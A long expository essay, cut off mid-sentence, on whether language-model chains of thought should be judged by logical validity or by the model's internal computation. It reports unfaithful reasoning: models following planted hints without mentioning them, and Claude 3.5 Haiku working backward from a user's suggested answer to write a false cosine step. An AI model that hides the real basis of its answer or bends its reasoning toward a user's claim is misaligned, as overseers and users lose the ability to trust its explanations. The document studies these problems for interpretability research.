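# Should chain-of-thought reasoning be judged by human standards of valid inference or by its internal structure?

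## Chains of thought, and the two questions asked of them

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. If a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more, a model asked how many are left may write that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and then answer 9. Each sentence or line that makes a claim or a move is a step. A teacher would check whether each step follows. An engineer would treat the text as a machine's output and look for what inside the machine produced the 9. Arguments over whether language models reason tend to mix these two questions. They need different evidence, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how the model produces the text.

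### How a model writes, one token at a time

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and output one more. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) formalize this procedure in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds to each vector a weighted mix of information from its own and earlier positions, and a smaller network then transforms each vector separately. The last vector in the final layer determines the next token, which the model appends to the text before running again. If w is the text so far and F(w) is the token that one run yields, the next run applies F to w followed by F(w).

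A model has a fixed number of layers, so a hard question gets no more of them than an easy one. As the text grows, attention covers more positions and the arithmetic per token increases, but the number of operations that can build on one another within a single run stays the same. This limits what a model can do if it has to answer at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, review proofs that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, such a transformer cannot handle inputs of every size when deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph or following a simple machine through a long series of state changes. In these problems each result feeds the next, so large enough inputs require more successive steps than the layers can provide.

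Writing out steps gets around the limit. Once the model has appended a token, that token is input to every later run, so a result from the last layer of one run re-enters at the first layer of the next. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state". The gain depends on how many tokens the model may write. It is slight if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, and with a polynomial number it can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) adds that T steps are enough for any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve.

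These theorems show what some setting of the network's weights could achieve, which may be well beyond what training finds. In the proofs, the tokens record the state and tape of a simulated computing machine, and they would do so equally well if no human could read them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Levy and colleagues accordingly suggest treating a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state" rather than an object that communicates information.

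The question is still part of the input while the model writes its answer, so attention can reach back to it directly, bypassing the steps in between. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain of thought and a shortcut that skips it. The model could produce the same text by either route.

### From a prompting method to reasoning models

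The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They placed eight worked examples, each with its steps written out, before a new question, and the model then wrote out steps of its own. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, this more than doubled the score of the largest models they tried. Small models gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical chains. To test whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain, the researchers had models write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed. Accuracy was about the same as without a chain, so the content of the steps seems to have mattered in those models.

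They left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but the title of their paper omits this caveat. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) emphasize this gap in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. In its technical sense, "chain of thought" means only intermediate text, but the phrase also suggests thinking in the everyday sense. A speaker can benefit from that suggestion and still fall back on the technical meaning when challenged.

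In 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers began training models to write chains of thought without any examples in the prompt, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. These are called reasoning models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe for one in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team took a base model and applied reinforcement learning, a procedure that makes rewarded outputs more likely. They rewarded correct final answers and adherence to a simple layout, but the reward placed no constraint on the reasoning itself. The accuracy of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, full of re-checks and fresh starts. They were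 also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added training towards a conversational style and a single language.

A writing habit survived in R1-Zero because chains with that habit tended to end in right answers. Valid steps may well help a model reach right answers, in which case training would favour them indirectly, but it did not reward them directly, and it gave no reward for text that matched the underlying computation. Outsiders have limited means of checking the result in commercial systems, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of their reasoning models.

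### A verdict and an explanation

In their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues already addressed both of the questions people now ask about chains of thought. To judge whether the reasoning was valid, they read 50 chains in which one of their models had reached the right answer, and found all but two logically and mathematically correct. Anyone who has the text and knows some arithmetic can repeat this check, and the verdict doesn't depend on how the text was produced. Checking the chains more carefully would not have explained whether the answer depended on the steps. To test that, they had the model give its answer first and write the chain afterwards, and accuracy fell back to roughly the level without a chain.

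*Valid*, *sound* and *correct* are terms for the verdict, and *faithful* is a term for the explanation. A step is valid if it follows from what precedes it, whoever wrote it and however it came about. An argument is sound if its steps are valid and its starting points are true. An answer is correct if it is the right one, even if the argument for it is bad. A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly represents the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as an account of why and how the model produced a particular output. It requires the text to identify the factors that made a causal difference and describe correctly how they relate, but not to list every operation in the network.

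*Plausible* means convincing to a human. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for separating plausible from faithful two years before chain-of-thought prompting, when most of the explanations under discussion were heat maps marking the words a model supposedly relied on. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions, because a sensible-looking heat map signals a right answer, but every heat map misdescribes how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because people who could tell by looking whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as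 a yes or no, because any explanation simplifies and someone will always find an input on which it fails.

Calling a chain *legible* is a weaker claim than calling it plausible. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) call a chain legible if a human can read and follow it. They explicitly exclude the quality of the reasoning, so a confused chain that tries wrong approaches can still get full marks for legibility. They separately score "coverage", which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output.

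Papers use "faithful" in different ways. *FACT-E* (2026) counts an erroneous intermediate step as a failure of faithfulness, so its test of whether a chain explains the model's answer is partly a test of whether the reasoning is correct. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) separates the two questions. It counts a chain with mistakes as faithful if the model actually made those mistakes, and a chain without mistakes as unfaithful if the model settled on the answer beforehand. Barez and colleagues list soundness, which loosely means meeting a field's standards of good reasoning, among four conditions for a faithful chain, but they add that it is not strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly. The *FaithCoT-Bench* usage is clearer, as a small sum shows.

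### One sum, two texts, four models

Two legible texts work out 17 × 6 and reach the correct answer, 102. Text A reads "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102". Text B reads "10 × 6 = 50, 7 × 6 = 52, 50 + 52 = 102". Every step in A is correct. In B, the two products are wrong but the addition is correct, and the answer is right because the errors happen to cancel.

Suppose two models write A and two others write B. An experimenter stops each model after the second line, changes 42 to 52 in A or 52 to 42 in B, and lets it continue. The test is possible because, as Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) explains, a model restarted on an edited chain cannot distinguish the edit from its own writing.

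| | The answer changes with the number | The answer stays at 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | Model gives 112: valid steps, and the answer depends on them | Valid steps, but the answer does not depend on the altered one |
| Text B | Model gives 92: two invalid steps, and the answer depends on them | Two invalid steps, and the answer does not depend on the altered one |

A reader can tell the rows apart by checking the arithmetic, but can't tell the columns apart, because the two models in each row wrote the same text. The model in the lower left made arithmetic mistakes that happened to lead to 102, and its chain accurately records them. In the upper right, the chain's reasoning is valid, but the 102 may have come from somewhere else, perhaps from a product the model had memorised. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls that chain sufficient because the answer could be derived from it, even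 though the chain did not cause the answer.

If the answer doesn't change, however, the evidence is ambiguous. The model may never have used the line, or it may have used it and then recomputed 7 × 6 when the altered number conflicted with the question. If the answer does change, the number mattered, but something the text doesn't mention may have mattered too, so dependence is only part of faithfulness.

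Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, built a real counterpart of the upper row. They trained very small transformers on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in an arithmetic that wraps round at 97, so that −1 becomes 96. A model could learn to compute the last number from the middle expression, or from the first expression while ignoring the middle. Both methods produce correct chains and fit clean training data perfectly. Wang and colleagues told them apart by replacing the 18 with a random number. When the training data was clean, the models' answers changed to match the replacement. Once errors in the middle expressions of the training data passed a certain frequency, the answers hardly changed. Results from three-layer networks doing modular arithmetic are little evidence of how often either method occurs in large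 models, but they show that both can arise from ordinary training.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds that in larger models, too, there is no consistently clear association, across data sets and models, between a chain's measured unfaithfulness and whether its answer is correct.

### What "internal structure" can mean

People who distrust human standards of inference for judging chains of thought often propose looking at internal structure instead, but they mean different things by that. Some mean the computation in the network, the vectors and attention weights that turned the text so far into the next token. Studying this computation requires access to the model's internals.

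Others use "internal structure" to mean how later steps depend on earlier ones within the chain. *FACT-E* splits a chain at every step and scores the link between the parts before and after each split. *RFEval* (2026) inserts altered reasoning and checks whether the stance changes in the reasoning that follows or in the answer. It separately checks whether the whole output is consistent. Researchers can do this kind of work from the text alone, by editing it and rerunning the model. It would show that 60 + 42 depends on the line above it, but not how the network multiplied 7 by 6.

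In anthropology, "internal structure" suggests a third meaning, the logic that a practice has on its own terms. Practitioners may follow that logic strictly even when the practice looks muddled to an outsider. R1-Zero's chains break off with "Wait" and start again, which is poor form in a written proof. A reader using this meaning would ask whether the interruptions follow a regular pattern and what each one contributes.

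There are four positions on these questions. The first holds that a chain of thought is an argument like any other, and that the rules of valid inference determine how good it is, whatever produced it. The second, which is close to the view of Barez and colleagues, holds that the text explains the answer only to the extent that it matches the model's computation, so judging it requires examining the model's internals. The third is interpretive and takes its method from anthropologists, who tried to make sense of unfamiliar reasoning, such as that of the Azande of central Africa, before judging it. The fourth denies that the text is reasoning at all. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who holds this view, told Quanta Magazine that it is like mumbling words to oneself to jog the memory, where it hardly matters what the words are.

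## Judging the steps by the rules of valid inference

Judging a chain of thought by the rules of valid inference makes sense if three conditions hold: whether a conclusion follows does not depend on who drew it or how, the model's users are relying on the argument it wrote, and they can check that argument without access to the network. There is a good case for each condition, and it is clearest in mathematics.

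### Laws of truth and habits of thought

The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic argument that the validity of an inference does not depend on who makes it. Many of his contemporaries treated logic as a branch of psychology, with laws that generalise about how people think. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Frege objected that this confuses how someone came to believe a statement with what proves it. Otherwise, he remarked, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem might have to allow for the phosphorus content of the human brain. In the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), he separated being true from being taken to be true. Psychologists can describe what people take to be true, but a mistake is still a mistake even if everyone makes it. He also imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. Someone who treats logic as psychology would have to say that their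 laws hold for them and ours for us, whereas Frege called their thinking a hitherto unknown kind of madness.

Frege's argument applies to language models with little change. If 102 follows from 60 + 42, it follows whether a child, a transformer or a random number generator wrote the line, and facts about the network can't change that. But the argument doesn't show that validity is the only thing worth asking about, which depends on what people want from the text.

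An engineer who copies a model's derivation into a bridge design relies only on that derivation. If the steps are valid and the premises true, the load limit is right, even if the model reached it by luck. But if she takes only the final number, she is trusting the model's track record, as people trust a calculator, and the written steps help her only to the extent that good steps tend to accompany right answers. So the claim that users rely on the argument is true of users who follow it.

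Outside experts can follow the reasoning only if the company shows them the text. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, is mathematically well-founded. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

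### Machine-written proofs

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. It is the clearest case of judging a proof without regard to who or what wrote it, because if Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) applied the idea on a large scale. It announced 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, and OpenAI cautioned that some of the others could contain errors. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's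 *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the more than half that lack a Lean check.

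The sign error made the written argument invalid regardless of what happened inside the model, so to that extent the episode favours judging the text. But a Lean check may not apply to the text that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, which proved the theorem but left the error in the written argument.

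Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of the same kind in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean estimate requires five. A bound involving pressure differs in both its form and its proof. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, Hindustan Times reports, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, proposes comparing the lemmas and constructions of a formal proof with those of a detailed written one, but concedes that this would not determine whether the two proofs match.

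The mismatch matters to someone who wants to grade the written steps, because Lean checked the steps of a different text, though it is harmless for a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. The manuscripts are also finished write-ups rather than chains of thought. OpenAI released only abridged summaries of the reasoning that led to them, covering ten of the 372 families of results. The best evidence for judging machine reasoning by the rules of inference therefore comes from texts that leave out most of the search for a proof.

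### What makes a step valid

Let Q be the question and s₁, s₂, …, sₙ the steps of a chain. Step i is valid if

Q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁ ⊨ sᵢ

which means that there is no possible situation in which the question's premises and all the earlier steps are true but sᵢ is false. Few real chains satisfy this literally, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. A story about a cafeteria does not imply that 23 − 20 = 3, for which one also needs arithmetic. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, deals with this by letting a step draw on statements in the text that are still in force (Γᵢ), on established results from outside it (Σᵢ) and on trivial rules and rewritings (Tᵢ). The step is valid if some selection of these is enough to derive its claim aᵢ, written Γᵢ ∪ Σᵢ ⊢ aᵢ with Tᵢ supplying the rules.

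Both definitions take the earlier steps as given, even if they are wrong. In text B of the previous section, the line 50 + 52 = 102 is valid although neither 50 nor 52 should be there. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim in a proof can leave the rest of the argument "locally valid but globally unsound". In classical logic, if a step contradicts the question, every statement follows from the two together, so all later steps count as valid. It therefore makes sense to look for the first error and stop there. *FaithSieve* (2026) defines this as the earliest step that makes a proof unreliable, and scores graders on both telling good proofs from bad and identifying that step.

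Even a small error rate makes an error likely somewhere in a long chain. If each step is valid with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps are all valid with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, a chain of 50 steps has no errors with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and a chain of 500 steps with probability below 0.01. For a 90% chance that all 500 steps are valid, a model could make an error at most about once in 4,700 steps on average.

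Yet reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero solve hard problems with very long chains. One reason is that errors cluster in the hard steps instead of occurring independently. The formula also treats every error as permanent, but reasoning models go back and rework their mistakes. Suppose a model makes an error in one step out of a hundred but fixes nine out of ten of its errors. Uncorrected errors then occur once in a thousand steps, and a fifty-step chain has about a 95% chance of containing none.

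Backtracking is also a problem for the definition. A chain that states x = 3 and later "no, x = 4" contains a contradiction, and any statement follows validly from a contradiction. The grader therefore has to track which claims the chain has withdrawn and judge each new step against the rest. Sun treats temporary assumptions similarly, dropping each one at the end of the case it was made for. The grader ends up judging an argument extracted from the chain, with the abandoned steps removed.

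### How often graders miss a bad step

The first systematic graders avoided these complications by working with artificial puzzles. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a data set called PrOntoQA from invented categories such as wumpuses and yumpuses. The sentences were so regular that a program could translate each line of a model's chain into formal logic and check it. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to real mathematics problems and trained a grader on them, a method called process supervision. When this grader picked the best of many candidate solutions, the answer was right on 78.2% of test problems, against 72.4% for a grader trained only on whether final answers were correct. These figures show that grading steps is useful for choosing answers, but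 they don't measure how many bad steps the grader missed.

In 2026, another language model usually grades a model's written proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. The models scored between 76.6% and 87.7% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Guessing would score 50%. A prompt that demanded step-by-step evaluation made the models reject correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suspect that a grader working line by line overlooks how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent gap.

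Graders also accept proofs they should reject. In the same experiments, some graders repeated a faulty inference and approved it. Others supplied a missing justification themselves and gave the proof credit for it, much as GPT-6 Astra repaired the bad factorisation while translating it into Lean.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to prevent this by having a model rewrite the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A model then checks each module separately. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. With the two statements side by side in one module, the checking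 model caught the mistake.

Results depend heavily on the material. On 200 machine-written solutions to competition problems, eight runs of either the modular method or a plain grader found around 90% of the invalid steps. Barkallah and colleagues then collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged. With eight runs, each method missed roughly 40% of these errors. Each also produced several objections per paper that matched no acknowledged error, although some of these may have been real errors. On 16 machine-written research proofs with referees' reports, a single run of the modular method with a stronger model, GPT-5.5, found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were correct.

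Sun reports better detection on 21 research-level proofs. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. One that had to spell out every step caught all 10 but failed to verify 3 of the valid ones. One of those three did not state that a certain group was linear, which specialists in that area assume by convention but the grader did not. The sample is small and comes from a single researcher, so the perfect detection rate shouldn't be given much weight.

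Stronger models have appeared since these tests and may grade better, but on this evidence, passing a model grader is much weaker evidence of validity than passing Lean. Human graders also make mistakes, including about which steps matter, so replacing the models with people would not remove the problem. This weakens the claim that anyone with the text can check the argument, which holds for the cafeteria apples problem but much less well for research mathematics. It doesn't count against validity as a standard, because an argument can be valid even when its validity is hard to establish.

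### Logic does not say what to write next

Better graders would not remove a difficulty raised by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. In *Change in View* (1986), he argued that logic is a theory of what follows from what, whereas reasoning is the process of changing one's beliefs, and that the rules of logic are not rules for reasoning. In one of his examples, Mary believes that if she looks in the cupboard she will see a box of cereal. She looks and sees none. Her belief and the fact that she is looking together imply that she sees a box, but she should not conclude this. She should give up her original belief, or perhaps look again. She can use logic to work out that her beliefs cannot all be true, but not to decide which one to drop.

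The rules of valid inference also don't determine which valid conclusions to draw. From 3 + 6 = 9 it follows that 3 + 6 = 9 or it is raining, and a chain could continue this way for pages without an invalid step. Saparov and He found a milder version of this problem in language models. The models they tested were mostly good at individual deductions, but they tended to fail when several valid steps were available, because they took one that led away from the goal and didn't find their way back. A grader that checks only validity would give such a chain full marks.

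Other steps in a chain are not meant as deductions. "Let me try x = 2" makes no claim, so it cannot follow or fail to follow from earlier steps. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, does make a claim, but one that goes beyond the evidence. If a car won't start and its lights are dim, a competent mechanic would say the battery is probably flat. This step is invalid by the formal definition because the premises could be true and the battery fine.

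Defenders of the standard can answer that they are judging the argument a chain arrives at, not the search for it. Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone discovers a result from what justifies it. If a model guesses that 2 is a root of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 and then works out that 8 − 24 + 22 − 6 = 0, the guess needs no defence. Defenders can likewise say that when models trained on invalid chains reach right answers, their arguments are still bad. The flat battery step becomes valid if the chain states its conclusion as a probability and includes the necessary numbers in its premises.

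Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game in which the premises include the probabilities. One of four buttons gives red 90% of the time, and the other three give red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Suppose the first press, on button A, gives red. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is the biased button rises from 1/4 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 37.5%. It follows that A is the best bet so far, but not that A is the biased button.

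People named the right button in about 61% of games, and the best models did about as well. A perfect player would do so in 67.8%. Guiomar and colleagues could also tell whether a player lost games by drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence or by pressing uninformative buttons. Several models with long chains of thought matched or beat people at drawing conclusions. All the models were worse than people at choosing which buttons to press, and the difference was significant in all but one of the conditions tested. Long chains reduced the losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced those from uninformative presses by only 3.0.

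This is close to Harman's distinction, with measurements added. It also shows that the choice of what to do next can be judged objectively, because the game has a best policy for pressing buttons, though that policy is not a rule about what follows from what. The defenders' answer works for the argument at the end of a chain, but it gives no way to judge much of what a reasoning model writes. A mechanic also has no table of exact probabilities to cite as premises.

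### Which human standard

The phrase "human standards of valid inference" could mean the rules of logic or the way people actually reason, and the two differ in well-known ways. For example, someone might argue that all fish can swim and all trout can swim, so all trout are fish. The conclusion is true but the argument is invalid, and replacing trout with ducks makes this obvious. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked people whether conclusions like this followed from their premises. The table shows how often they said yes.

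| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. This tendency to judge an argument by its conclusion is called belief bias. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues ran similar tests on language models, including DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022). The models had a similar bias and reasoned better about believable situations than about unrealistic or abstract ones. If models were judged by how closely they match the way people actually reason, these errors would count in their favour.

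More recent models can differ from people in the opposite direction, by being too literal. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 313 people with 25 models in four languages. In one item, Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and the lawn has not been mowed. Going by what Mary said, did Paul get the money? In logic the question is open, because the sentence doesn't specify what happens if he doesn't mow. People said no in more than 88% of such cases, because they took "if" to mean "only if". But when they read that there was pizza in the oven if John was hungry, and that he wasn't hungry, 57% of their answers were that the pizza was there anyway.

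Twelve of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, closely followed the logical truth table. Eight others read "if" as "only if" in every sentence, including the one about pizza. Morosi and colleagues scored answers against the ordinary human reading, so GPT-5 did badly for following textbook logic, though an examiner in a logic course would have given it high marks.

The defenders have a good reply to belief bias, which comes from Frege. The 71% in the table is an error rate only because the arguments are invalid whatever people think of them. If human habit set the standard, there would be no bias. The defenders' standard is therefore logic itself, which people often fall short of. The psychologist Alexander Luria even met farmers in Central Asia who declined to draw a conclusion from premises they could not vouch for.

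The rules of inference are harder to apply to the sentence about the lawn, because the people who said that Paul got nothing were not obviously making a mistake. They understood Mary as she most likely meant to be understood, and if her sentence means "only if", their conclusion is valid. Similarly, a proof that relies on the specialists' convention that the group is linear is valid to its intended readers but has a gap for anyone who reads it word for word. In both cases, someone has to settle what the text means, including what it leaves unstated, before applying the rules.

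## Explaining the answer by the model's internal computation

Suppose a hospital's model reads a chest scan as showing cancer and writes a rationale that any radiologist would accept. If the model was responding to a mark that one brand of scanner leaves on its images, its diagnoses will be unreliable at a hospital with different scanners, and checking the rationale would not reveal this. People who need to predict how a model will behave on new cases therefore want to know what produced its answer. According to the second position, the explanation for the answer lies in the network's internal computation, and the text is at best a partial record of that computation.

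### Why the text may misdescribe the computation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, which is roughly an understanding of the model that people can rely on for important decisions. They were responding to the common practice of presenting chains of thought as a way to interpret the model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought did this, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems.

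The argument that chains are not sufficient to explain answers rests on examples in which the text left out something that affected the answer. In hint tests, models often follow a planted cue without mentioning it. Models also correct errors without saying so. A chain might give a triangle's longest side as 16 and then, a few lines later, use the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the 13 must have come from a computation that the chain doesn't mention.

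Barez and colleagues trace such gaps to the fact that transformers do many things at once, while text presents one step at a time. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer as a fact, find it in the eight times table and calculate it in the same run, but a written step describes only one of these routes. If researchers block one route, another can take over, which they call the Hydra effect. This would explain why a model can still answer 12 after someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its chain of thought on the square root of 144.

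Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from small models. A sequential account of parallel computation can also be true, just as a historian can truthfully describe a battle one sentence at a time although the fighting happened all at once. Parallel computation guarantees that a chain of thought will omit things, but Barez and colleagues accept that whether it misleads depends on whether the omissions matter.

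They also consider the reply that an unfaithful rationale can be useful. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justify it with textbook medicine, which a doctor can check. They grant this benefit but worry that such a rationale invites too much trust and hides biases in how the model decides. A doctor avoids these problems by checking that the argument is sound, as the engineer does by following a derivation. A hospital is exposed to them if it treats good arguments as a sign that the model is reliable.

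Barez and colleagues say less about why a chain of thought is not necessary. The simplest support for that claim is that researchers can sometimes explain an answer the model gave without one.

### Tracing an answer through the network

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains answers given by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, in terms of the model's internal computation. It uses attribution graphs, which a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes in full. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

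The network's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the parts of the network that contain these neurons. The substitute approximates the output of those parts using 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable. The researchers looked at the passages of text that activated each feature and gave it a label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

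They then ran the prompt through the network with the substitute in place. Wherever the substitute's output differed from the original's, they added an error term to make up the difference. They copied the attention mechanism's behaviour on that prompt from the original model instead of replacing it. With all this fixed, they could calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The result is a graph with features as points and contributions as arrows. To make it readable, they removed weak contributions and grouped related features by hand.

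In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates features for saying a capital, and these two sets of features together make "Austin" more likely. A direct connection from Dallas to Austin works alongside this longer route.

The graph describes a substitute for Haiku, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. The researchers tested it by intervening in Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce. Haiku had made a two-step inference without writing either step, and the inference was good by the standards of the previous section.

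### A sum and a cosine

Given 36 + 59, Haiku answered 95, and the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave something near 92. The other found the last digit from a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

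The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers had found no such procedure in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data but learned to add through a separate process, so its explanations need not match how it adds.

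Every step of Haiku's account is valid, so a grader checking only the arithmetic would pass it. Barez and colleagues cite this case as evidence against chains of thought, but it is weaker evidence than they imply. Haiku wrote the account after answering, in reply to a question, so the answer could not have depended on it. The case does show that a model can give a fluent and correct derivation that has little to do with how it calculates.

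Haiku uses the memorised table in more than one prompt. The same feature for 6 + 9 was active when Haiku predicted the year 1995 in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year can be calculated from the volume number and the date the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Their second case does involve a chain of thought. Haiku had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied this by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, getting 0.8 by dividing 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write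 0.8. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader who checked it with a calculator might have thought Haiku had simply rounded.

For comparison, the researchers gave Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Haiku working from the square root of 64, which matched its written reasoning. The researchers then changed the suggested answer in both problems. Haiku's chain consistently ended at the suggested answer in the cosine problem, but Haiku still found the right root in the other. This comparison is enough to show that only the cosine chain depended on the suggestion, and anyone could run it without access to the network. The graph also shows how the suggestion got into the chain. It doesn't show why Haiku used the suggestion, because that depends on attention, which the method takes as given.

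The model's written reasoning can also match the graph. In a medical example, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, severe abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom to check for. Haiku answered visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active though the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. The rationale Haiku wrote after its original answer named pre-eclampsia, so it matched the computation on the main point.

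### What the internal state gives away before the text does

An attribution graph explains one output token, so researchers who study long chains more often use probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact out of a model's internal state. If h is the vector at some layer, the simplest kind gives each possible answer a score

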